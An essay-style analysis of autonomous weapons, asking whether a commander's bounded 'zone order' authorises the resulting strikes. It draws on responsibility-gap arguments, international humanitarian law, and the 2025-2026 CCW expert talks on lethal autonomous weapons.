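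East Germany gave something close to a zone order in peacetime. It lined its western border with mines and automatic guns set off by a wire, and told its guards to stop people from crossing at all costs. After reunification, German courts convicted former leaders over the deaths. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found no fault with those convictions, and held that the mines and automatic guns, with their indiscriminate effect, had flagrantly breached fundamental rights. The case helps both sides, because it condemns killing by category outside war but also shows judges treating leaders in East Berlin as the killers of people they had never heard of.

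Which of the two bodies of law applies can change while a munition is in the air. Suppose the enemy brigade surrenders at 10:00 and looters drive off in one of its armoured carriers. Stopping them is now a police matter, so the state would have to justify killing those particular looters, but the carrier still matches the munition's stored description. Brehm therefore wants people to keep track of which rules apply and adjust the operation in time. Even in combat, she would require active and constant control over every individual attack, though frequent periodic checks could be enough. A six-hour order might pass this test, but only with a working radio link.

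The organisations best known for opposing these weapons now ask for less than Asaro's principle implies. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) described their original aim as a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the chair's draft or a stronger one. She specifically supported keeping its limits on target type, time, space and number of engagements, which would make little sense if every zone order were illegitimate. She also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, but said this could wait for treaty negotiations. The November conference later gave no mandate for those negotiations.

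Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) likewise welcomed a draft that regulates the weapons and called for a binding treaty based on it. The coalition backed the draft's rule on responsibility and said that responsibility means something only where people have meaningful control. A defender of zone orders could accept both claims and argue that tight bounds are a form of control.

### What a delegate has to take on

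Asaro's point about responsible subordinates does not depend on how capable software becomes. A commander may attack the enemy only if he meets certain duties, such as checking the target and sparing those who surrender. If he lets a lieutenant choose when to fire, the lieutenant takes on the duties that go with that choice and can fail in them. A munition cannot take on duties, so its malfunction is not a failure of duty. On this argument, the commander has therefore delegated nothing to it. He has left part of the choice unmade, and because nobody else makes it, nobody has decided on the death that follows.

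But a person can decide on a death without choosing the victim. Someone who leaves a poisoned bottle of whisky on a park bench has killed whoever drinks it, and it would be odd to deny that the poisoner decided on the death just because he never saw the drinker. Similarly, the commander at the bridge decided that tank crews should die, even if he did not choose which ones.

An opponent can accept this and point out that the poisoner has committed murder. Authorisation must also make the killing permissible, and that depends partly on duties that arise only when the target appears. The commander's earlier decision does not fulfil those duties if nobody is in a position to notice raised hands or a bus. This is probably the best form of the conceptual argument, and it makes the objection depend on where the weapon is used. On an empty salt flat, against vehicles without crews, there would be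 very little for anyone to notice.

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks a similar question about starting wars. He imagines a state that leaves an autonomous system on guard in peacetime. The system detects a threat from an armed group abroad and attacks before any minister knows of it. Phillips asks whether the state has gone to war. He argues that the society in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, and this society could not, even though the state had authorised the system to protect it.

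A veto is also a useful test for single strikes, because it treats authorisation as something a person maintains after launch. It cannot be an absolute requirement, since a gunner gives up the veto as soon as the shell leaves the barrel. But the gunner gives it up for perhaps half a minute, compared with six hours for a commander whose munitions have no radio link.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

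Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that an army owes its enemies someone who can accept responsibility for each death, because otherwise it treats the people it kills like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and asks whom a court should try.

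Sparrow argues that blaming the programmers would be unfair if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people. They may have warned the buyers of this risk, and they could not predict or control what a system designed to learn would do, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for the acts of their grown-up children. The commander accepted a risk by launching the weapon, as a gunner does when firing shells that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the commander who takes the blame.

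Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to make decisions outside the commander's control too, without being able to bear full responsibility for them.

The munitions at the bridge are probably not yet autonomous enough for Sparrow's objection to apply. His 2007 list of existing weapons included the BAT, an American munition that homed in on tanks by their sound and, according to one source, could find, identify and attack them by itself. He still thought existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. On that basis, the commander would answer for the crane as a gunner answers for a stray shell. But his objection to landmines suggests the opposite. He says that nobody takes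 responsibility for who is and is not killed by them, and the same is true of which tank crew drives into the rectangle.

In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, he accepts that confining an autonomous weapon to a "kill box" might greatly reduce attacks on the wrong targets, especially when the weapon is used against tanks, ships or aircraft. Such a weapon might even distinguish military from civilian objects more reliably than people do. But he doubts that a boundary would help it to recognise a crew who had surrendered, or a ship too badly damaged to fight.

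### Robillard's reply

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the responsibility gap rests on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it is responsible for what it does and has rights or interests that its owners must respect. If it is not, it is more like an institution built out of software, and the people who designed and deployed it are responsible, as they would be for an office of clerks.

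Robillard prefers the second answer. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025), a restatement for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, he doubts that any program will ever be conscious and describes artificial intelligence as its programmers' collective intentions in physical form. He also warns that talk of a gap gives engineers and officers an excuse. If they believe that the machine's decisions have nothing to do with them, they have less reason to find out what went wrong.

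Child soldiers are a problem for this reply, because children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. So this middle ground is coherent, even if no weapon has reached it. For present weapons, Robillard seems right that only people can be responsible.

Those people did not necessarily decide on every death. At the bridge, an engineer chose the training images, a tester accepted an error rate, a staff officer drew the rectangle and the commander signed the order. All of them wanted the munitions to destroy enemy tanks, so it is reasonable to say that together they decided on the death of the tank crew. None of them wanted to attack a crane, and their combined decisions do not amount to a decision to attack one. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, accepts that nobody may be morally responsible for a genuine accident,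 and finds this no more troubling than any other unforeseeable malfunction in war.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes a different part of the argument, the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. The commander at the bridge could have left the munitions on the ground, so he had control over whether anyone died, though not over who did.

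### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Moral responsibility is easier to assign than criminal guilt. Suppose one of the munitions mistakes the crane for a tank and kills the crane's driver and seven people in a minibus behind it. Tests had shown that the software makes this kind of mistake in one in twenty strikes, and the commander had read the results.

Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could charge the commander with intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The charge would probably fail, because he meant to attack tanks. Judges can infer intent from the choice of weapon, as the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired cluster rockets at Zagreb in 1995. But those rockets could not hit a specific target in a crowded city, and using a munition that picks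 the right target nineteen times out of twenty is much weaker evidence of intent to attack civilians.

The prosecutor could instead charge him with launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but would have difficulty proving that knowledge. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person knows of a consequence if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the Court's appeal judges have read this as requiring virtual certainty. If all six munitions strike, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 26 per cent. The commander therefore knew of a serious risk, but did not know that civilians would die.

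A headquarters that issued a hundred such orders could be virtually certain that some would go wrong, even though no commander could be certain that his own would. Criminal trials deal with particular attacks and defendants, so they may convict nobody for deaths that the force as a whole could have predicted.

Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, would be easier to prove. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Yugoslav tribunal held that this includes recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. But the Protocol's separate grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive. National law may require less. American military law, for example, treats a killing by culpable negligence as manslaughter. Schmitt and Thurnher's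 assurance that somebody will be guilty of a war crime therefore holds only for the worst deployments, and depends partly on which court hears the case.

Command responsibility does not fill the gap either. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit one. The doctrine would apply to a brigade commander who ignored signs that a lieutenant was deliberately sending munitions over a market. In 2013, Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that the rules on command responsibility might need amending. He also suggested assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, and fitting weapons with recorders so that investigators could review every lethal use.

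### When the state answers

The state can be responsible when no individual is guilty, as when the clerk mistyped the end time. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for its soldiers' conduct even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It cannot escape responsibility by showing that the munition behaved unexpectedly, because its soldiers launched it.

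Even if the deaths in the minibus are attributable to the state, it is in the wrong only if it also broke a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the expected harm was not excessive, the killings may not have breached IHL, and the state may owe the families no reparation. The state has more to justify where human rights law governs the killing.

In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, believing the three were about to detonate a car bomb. They had no bomb with them. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, and did not find that the soldiers' actions alone broke the law. It still held the United Kingdom responsible, by ten votes to nine, because the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly.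 A court could examine a zone order in the same way, by asking how officials had chosen the area, tested the software and allowed for mistakes.

None of this proves that anyone authorised the strike, since a commander can be liable even for crimes that he forbade and then failed to punish. Authorisation can also exist without liability. If a commander orders a lawful strike on a tank, he has authorised the crew's deaths, but nobody is legally liable for them. A defender of zone orders who lists many people who could be sued or prosecuted has therefore answered Sparrow's objection, at least in part, but not Asaro's.

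### Twenty seconds per target

A rule that a person must approve each target would not prevent the reflexive button-pressing that the US delegation described in Geneva. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to score people by how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army used its output although checks had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man.

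The army disputed this account, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It added that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict over what the system was for, but both could be true about the approvals, since officers may neglect a check that their orders require.

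Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and aircrews dropped the bombs. This makes it a difficult case for Asaro's side. If the officers' account is right, a person decided in each case but added almost nothing to the software's output. A commander who spent an evening studying the bridge, the traffic and the test results before signing a zone order would have exercised far more judgement.

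Asaro anticipated this point in 2012, when he wrote that a human decision is necessary but not sufficient. The person must also have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. He would therefore reject both the 20-second approval and the zone order, and he sees no reason to lower the standard for machines because an army has let its people fall below it.

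This reply is consistent, but inspectors who applied it would have to look at how long officers spent, what they saw and how often they said no. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that official authorisation and routine erode moral restraint in the people who use such weapons, which is a reason to expect that standards will slip. Routine could have the same effect on commanders who sign zone orders every morning.

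An army that wanted more than a nominal decision about each person could have made time for one, although lack of time in war is the most obvious defence of quick approvals. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, a hundred officers working eight hours a day would need about 23 days. Half an hour might still be too little, and some of the information would be out of date by the time of the strike.

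## The view that authorisation holds only within strict limits

A commander's evening of studying the bridge, the traffic and the test results is useful only if conditions the next morning are close to those he studied. On the middle view of zone orders, a commander therefore authorises a strike only if the bounds let him foresee and limit its effects.

To authorise force is to make it permitted, and whether force can be permitted in war depends on what it hits and who is nearby. A gunner can look, but a commander who will not be there can only consider the strikes the order allows and ask whether he would approve each one. If the zone covers a closed approach road for one hour, he can probably answer. If it also takes in the town and the order lasts until the following evening, he can't, and he would be signing without knowing what he had permitted. Tighter limits on area and time rule out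 possible strikes until he can judge the ones that remain.

A loose order therefore does not authorise even the strikes that turn out well. If munitions roam over the town all day and happen to kill only a tank crew, the commander has been lucky. Similarly, the law treats blind shelling of a town as an indiscriminate attack even if every shell lands on a soldier.

The ICRC gave the legal version of this argument at the September 2026 talks in Geneva. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The delegate denied that this was a new standard. Additional Protocol I already classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker cannot limit the weapon's effects as the Protocol requires.

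The ICRC was discussing compliance with the law rather than authorisation. The two tests are linked in a zone order, because a commander who cannot tell whether the strikes would be lawful does not know enough to permit them.

### What the Red Cross wants

In its May 2021 position, the ICRC urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons out of places where there are civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise a weapon and switch it off in time. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, says the ICRC asked in 2024 for more detail on the limits to area, duration and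 target types.

By August 2026 the experts had a draft report, and the ICRC was mainly trying to protect it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and proposed two more clauses. One would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any others whose target profile represents a person. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC did not ask for a clause on keeping the weapons away from civilians, perhaps because it thought the limits on area and time could achieve the same thing.

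The first clause takes its wording from the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine but applies it to any autonomous weapon. It would therefore ban connecting a camera to a machine gun, which a state may now do even though it may not connect a tripwire to a Claymore.

The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. Both arguments concern risk, and better sensors could weaken the first. In 2021 the ICRC had also relied on ethical grounds, which do not depend on how well sensors work.

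Neither clause would protect the tank crew at the bridge. The munition's stored description is of a vehicle, so under the ICRC's rules it could kill three soldiers inside a tank but could not target one soldier walking beside it. That is odd if the objection is to machines killing people, but it makes more sense if the main concern is mistakes, because the figure on the road could be a farmer or a prisoner, and a thermal camera might not show the difference.

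### Why a tank differs from a house

Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, since armies build tanks to fight. A farmhouse does not, but it can qualify by its use if enemy officers run a command post from it.

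Suppose the commander learns at 05:30 that the enemy is directing the crossing from that farmhouse, and programs a munition to strike it at some point before noon. The officers leave at 08:00 and the family comes home an hour later. The munition's sensors detect no change in the roof all morning, although the building stopped being a lawful target when the officers left. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. By contrast, a tank that was a lawful target at dawn is very likely still one at 09:40.

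There are exceptions. A tank may be a burnt-out wreck or a monument outside a museum, and destroying either would bring no military advantage. A tank's crew may have climbed out to surrender. The ICRC claims only that the risk is "significantly lower", which seems right.

The restriction would keep an advance judgement about a target from going out of date, but it has no effect on what the munition recognises or on who is nearby. The repair firm's crane was never a military objective, and the munition attacks it because it resembles one. A tank is still a military objective when a full bus is beside it, so the restriction would not protect the passengers. The commander would need other limits to deal with these dangers.

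The restriction would also affect armed forces very unevenly. An army fighting another army could still use autonomous weapons against most of the targets it wants them for, such as warships, radars and armoured vehicles. An army fighting insurgents in pick-up trucks would lose nearly all its targets for these weapons, because a pick-up becomes a military objective only through its use. Armed forces could object that the rule denies them a precise weapon in the wars they fight most often. But those wars tend to take place among civilians who drive the same trucks, and a drone operator could still identify an armed truck and fire a guided munition at it.

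States have not accepted the restriction. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would have had states limit autonomous weapons to "military objects", which is not a standard legal term and could be read to include a house in military use. The ICRC treats this restriction as an earlier form of its own proposal. By July 2026 it was no longer in the draft.

### Controls on the weapon, the place and the people

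Boulanin and colleagues' three kinds of control, from their 2020 report for SIPRI and the ICRC, are the practical side of this view.

**Controls on the weapon** are the bounds and safeguards such as a timer that destroys or disables the weapon. At the bridge, the commander could cut the order from six hours to one, shrink the rectangle to the approach road, allow two strikes instead of six, and choose a smaller warhead. These settings keep working even if the enemy jams the radio. However, a limit on target types depends on how accurately the sensor identifies targets.

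**Controls on the environment** reduce the harm a mistake can do. The brigade could close the road, put up barriers, warn the villages, or wait for an hour when nobody uses the bridge. If the crane is somewhere else, it doesn't matter that the software would have mistaken it for a tank. But these controls require the commander to hold the ground, or at least know what is happening on it. His soldiers can close the road on the near bank but not on the far bank, which the enemy holds. Civilians may also ignore the warnings, as many did in Vietnam's free-fire zones.

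**Controls through human-machine interaction** keep an operator watching who can stop the attack. Of the three kinds of control, only these can deal with an event nobody foresaw, such as a school evacuating across the bridge. They require a working communications link, an operator who is paying attention, and an attack slow enough for them to intervene.

Boulanin and colleagues expect commanders to combine these controls to suit the case, and one control can partly make up for another. A commander who expects to lose the video feed at 07:00 could end the order then, or let it run until noon only if the road is closed. A warship in the open sea can leave its anti-missile gun on automatic because incoming targets are fast, little else is nearby, and the crew is beside the switch.

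However, closing the road does not help a tank crew who want to surrender, because they are already inside the rectangle. A shorter order only makes it less likely that they will try to surrender while it is in force. If surrenders are likely that morning, either someone has to watch for them or the commander has to do without the munitions.

### From the December draft to the September report

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS had much the same structure as the middle view. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It then said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the weapons to comply with international law, and listed measures that states "should" take.

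The draft said that states should make sure that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". States should also keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and make sure that someone could deactivate it in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself. The draft barred commanders from using a weapon with unforeseeable effects, but it only recommended the limits that would make the effects foreseeable.

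States argued over this text until the last night of the session in September 2026. They finished in the early hours of the 5th, but the report was officially adopted on Friday the 4th because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock. The report is not binding. The table compares the December draft with what the chair and Human Rights Watch reported about the changes.

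| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Law that the weapons must meet | International law, in particular IHL | The law applicable in armed conflict (the chair) or IHL alone (Human Rights Watch) |
| Number of engagements | One of four limits | Missing from the chair's proposal early in the week |
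| Changes that a system makes to its own mission | None that are significant without a human | None that are "material" (3 September draft) |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States to refrain, with exceptions for training | Removed on 3 September |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |

Delegates spent a good deal of time on the reversed order of "control" and "human judgement". Israel thought the old order suggested that people must control the weapon continuously. The British delegate argued that armed forces control their weapons through the organisation and the equipment as well as through the person at the screen. Pakistan's delegate answered that only people limit the area, set the hours and describe the target, so the text should not imply that a machine might exercise control over itself. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal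 because it already regarded the old wording as a major concession, but it was willing to consider the change if the text as a whole kept the essence of human control.

The chair's proposal also let people exercise control "directly or indirectly". A zone order depends on the word "indirectly", since its limits are an indirect form of control. Nigeria's delegate accepted this wording on condition that it did not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement".

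In his revised draft of 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken their existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The chair also preferred "material" to words such as "substantially", which he found unhelpfully ambiguous, though "material" may be no clearer.

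### The last-minute cuts

Further cuts were made before the text was final. Human Rights Watch found that the adopted report no longer referred to the weapons' design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes, but did not specify which state had sought which cut. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Israel had sought changes too, proposing earlier in the week to delete both the ethical language and the wider reference to international law. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

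Human Rights Watch may slightly overstate one of the losses when it reports that the text now covers only IHL. When the chair presented the report a week later, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. That is close to a phrase the United States had proposed, which Norway had taken to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. On that reading, more of the original meaning would remain than Human Rights Watch suggests.

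For the middle view, the most serious cut is the one to the predictability and reliability requirements. The ICRC had argued that these requirements gave practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander cannot foresee how a munition will affect traffic on a bridge if nobody can predict what the munition will do. The chair said that the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker, because an officer could meet it by understanding that a weapon is unpredictable. Preventing him from using the weapon would then depend on the separate prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects, and on his honesty about what he could foresee.

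The limit on the number of engagements may also have been cut. The chair's proposal early in the week kept target types, duration and geographical scope but dropped the number, apparently because "scale of operation" already covered it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts, and the chair did not mention it when he presented the report.

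Norway's delegate gave the best reason for keeping the cap on strikes. A weapon that has used up its permitted strikes needs a new authorisation, which gives a person the chance to check that it is doing what the order intended. At the bridge, the commander could allow two strikes, look at the results, and then decide whether to allow two more. A cap also limits the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. If low sun at 07:30 made every lorry look like a tank, six munitions might destroy six lorries without a cap, but a cap of two strikes would limit the loss to two.

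### A column or a class

These limits apply only to weapons the text covers, so delegates also argued over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. The description excludes certain cases in which people have chosen a "specific group of targets", and some delegations wanted to know what that phrase meant. A few hours before the report's adoption, the chair read out an understanding for the record, which is in the UN transcript.

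He said the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If they have specified only a class of objects and the system picks which ones within it, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

In the bridge example, this puts the line between the third and fourth stages. The nine vehicles in the column are a specific group, because someone looked at them and judged them to be the enemy's, while "tracked armoured vehicles in the rectangle before noon" is a class. The commander's foresight about the column comes from having looked at the targets, but for a class it has to come from the bounds, so rules on bounds are most needed there. Attacking the column still carries some danger, since it may have reached the town by the time the munitions arrive.

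An order to attack "that brigade" is harder to classify. The staff have identified a formation by name, which seems to meet the chair's test. But if its vehicles are scattered along thirty kilometres of road, the munitions can find them only by detecting the types of vehicle the brigade uses. Another unit's vehicles, or a captured one now towing a farm trailer, would match just as well. It would make more sense to treat the brigade as a class until somebody has found the actual vehicles.

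The chair also recorded that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The experts had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A capability test is difficult to reconcile with an exception for specific groups. A munition that can search a rectangle by itself keeps that ability when the commander sends it against nine known vehicles. Read strictly, the test would cover the munition whether it was sent to search a zone or to attack those vehicles, and the exception would exempt only weapons that cannot search a zone. The chair said that the sentences should be read "together and consistently", which does not resolve the difficulty.

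No delegation challenged the chair's understanding when he invited comments. Türkiye said on this point only that it regarded the description as without prejudice to future understandings. States will probably cite this understanding if they disagree later, though it is not part of the text and does not forbid anything. A zone order falls on the regulated side of his line, and whether it is acceptable depends on the measures that go with it.

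### Whether every limit is required

The delegates disagreed about whether those measures are required. The ICRC considers them "all required" for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary from case to case. Canada's delegate did not regard them as "existing or cumulative obligations" and wanted states to choose among them according to the circumstances. Israel called them practical tools for particular situations and said that South Korea and the United States shared its understanding.

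Canada's position is easiest to defend at sea. A frigate's zone moves with the ship, and its captain may need protection for the whole voyage. If seven missiles attacked, a gun limited to six strikes would not fire at the last one. A rule that required a fixed area, an end time and a maximum number of strikes could get the crew killed without protecting anyone else.

The ICRC could answer that it is not asking for any particular figure, so the captain could set the cap at the number of rounds on board and describe the area as a certain distance around the ship. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that two of the measures required only that users "can" do certain things, not that they do them every time. On this reading, the two sides are fairly close and differ mainly over whether a commander may leave one of the limits blank. At the bridge, where there is time to fill in every limit, Canada's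 argument gives little reason to leave any of them out.

Several delegations worried mainly about where Canada's flexibility would lead. Bangladesh thought that phrases such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. Pakistan's delegate did not want the measures to become a menu, and suggested that if states could not agree to make them mandatory, they should at least not call them optional. The chair had drafted an opening sentence that did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever". But a commander could not learn from that sentence whether he must set a maximum number of strikes.

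A more basic objection is that the measures set no maximum area or time. The ICRC's delegate mentioned this in their favour, to show how modest they were. But a critic can reply that a state could let a weapon search an entire province for a month and still truthfully report that it had limited the area and the duration.

The states that wrote Amended Protocol II agreed on numerical limits for mines, such as 72 hours for an unfenced tripwire under watch and 30 days for a self-destruct timer. An outsider can check a timer against such a limit. A single limit on an autonomous weapon's area would be harder to justify, because two square kilometres is a large area in a town but a very small one in the Atlantic. The danger also depends on the combination of area and duration, and on how much civilian traffic passes through.

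Supporters of the middle view therefore have to rely on the general test of whether the person responsible can anticipate and limit the effects. Its weakness is that the officer who applies it also wants to make the attack. The proportionality test has the same weakness, and armies have applied it for decades with mixed results. Each state could address this by setting its own maximum area and time for each weapon in each kind of terrain, and requiring commanders to ask a superior if they want more. This would fit easily into existing rules of engagement and leave a written record for investigators.

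### The mandate of November 2026

The adopted report went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The ICRC also wanted negotiations in 2027. By September, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Despite this majority, a few states could block them because the parties decide by consensus.

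Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. The United States also opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop".

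During their two-year mandate, the experts can also recommend the instrument's legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this path was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument.

So far the parties have agreed only that there should be an instrument. They have not agreed whether it will be binding, whether it will prohibit weapons that target people, or whether it will restrict other weapons to targeting objects such as tanks and radars. The president expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. A zone order against tanks would almost certainly be in the second group, and the experts have until late 2028 to decide whether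 to cap its area, hours and number of strikes.

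## Whether one decision can lawfully cover many strikes

A cap on the number of strikes limits what one order can do, but it does not settle whether a single decision can make all those strikes lawful. Authorising force partly means making it permitted, and a commander cannot permit what the law of war forbids. The commander at the bridge has one legal judgement to make if the law treats everything that follows a launch as one attack, but if it treats each strike as a separate attack, the order must be lawful for each of up to six strikes.

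### What counts as an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. Most of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to attacks, so the definition affects when and how often someone must perform them. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that it does not fix when an attack begins or ends. If a munition circles for hours, the attack could begin when the staff enter the target settings, when someone launches the munition, or when it reaches the area and starts to search.

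One suggestion is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, but people can disagree about that too. A mine might endanger a farmer from the day a soldier lays it, or only once the farmer walks towards it. A munition might endanger a tank crew from launch, or only after its software has picked their tank.

On what can be called the launch reading, everything a weapon does under one order is a single attack, whereas on the strike reading each engagement of a target is a separate attack.

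The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts one attack for each person or object that the weapon engages, however many munitions hit it at once, and treats all these attacks as starting when a human activates the weapon. Two munitions that hit the same tank together are therefore one attack, while two that hit different tanks are two attacks that both began at activation. The starting point matters because the ICRC holds that only people may make the legal assessments, and nobody can make them once the weapon is selecting targets without human input.

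### The case for one attack

Parts of Article 57 fit the launch reading well. Planners must refrain from "deciding to launch" an attack that may cause excessive civilian harm, and the commander at the bridge makes only one decision to launch. In ordinary military language, a battery that fires forty shells at a trench makes one attack, and lawyers don't expect a new assessment for each shell.

Mines are another precedent. Amended Protocol II applies several of its rules when soldiers lay a mine, and the ICRC cites this as support for dating an attack from activation. But it supports the launch reading at least as much, because soldiers who lay a minefield usually make one judgement for all the mines in it.

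The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, whom Sari cites, makes a practical point about the narrowest definition of an attack, under which each firing counts as one. If a person had to make a fresh legal judgement before every strike, nobody could use an autonomous weapon as designed. Kwik attributes much of the disagreement over whether these weapons are lawful to different assumptions about how much one attack includes.

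Schmitt and Thurnher come close to this reading by focusing on the decision to launch. Israel also came close to it in September 2026, when it objected to a text that might require a human determination for each use, although its delegate did not define "attack".

The launch reading gives commanders a bad incentive to write larger orders, because a strike that would be unlawful by itself is easier to offset among eight strikes than among two.

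### The case for counting each strike

The strike reading has more support in the rules about targets. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military, and Article 51 prohibits attacks that nobody has directed at a specific military objective. A commander could also easily evade the ban on treating separate targets in a town as one target if putting them in the same order made them one attack.

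Sari traces the emphasis on particular targets to a Red Cross draft of 1958, which would have required planners to make sure the objectives were military and "duly identified". He also finds it in later judgments. Dragomir Milošević, who took over command of the Bosnian Serb siege of Sarajevo from Galić, defended attacks by pointing to the character of the zones where they took place. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges rejected this in 2009 and instead looked at who the targets were in each incident.

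That ruling counts against any commander who relies on the zone alone. It does not show that a person must check each target, because the tribunal considered shelling and sniping by people, not a weapon that compares each vehicle to a description before it strikes.

Writers who favour the strike reading disagree about what follows from it. Diego Mauri, an international lawyer, holds that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Richard Moyes, a disarmament campaigner, argues that a human must also apply legal judgement to each attack on a specific objective at a specific time. On his view, the zone order at the bridge fails however tight its bounds are. Brehm is less strict, and wanted active control over every individual attack but thought frequent checks could be enough.

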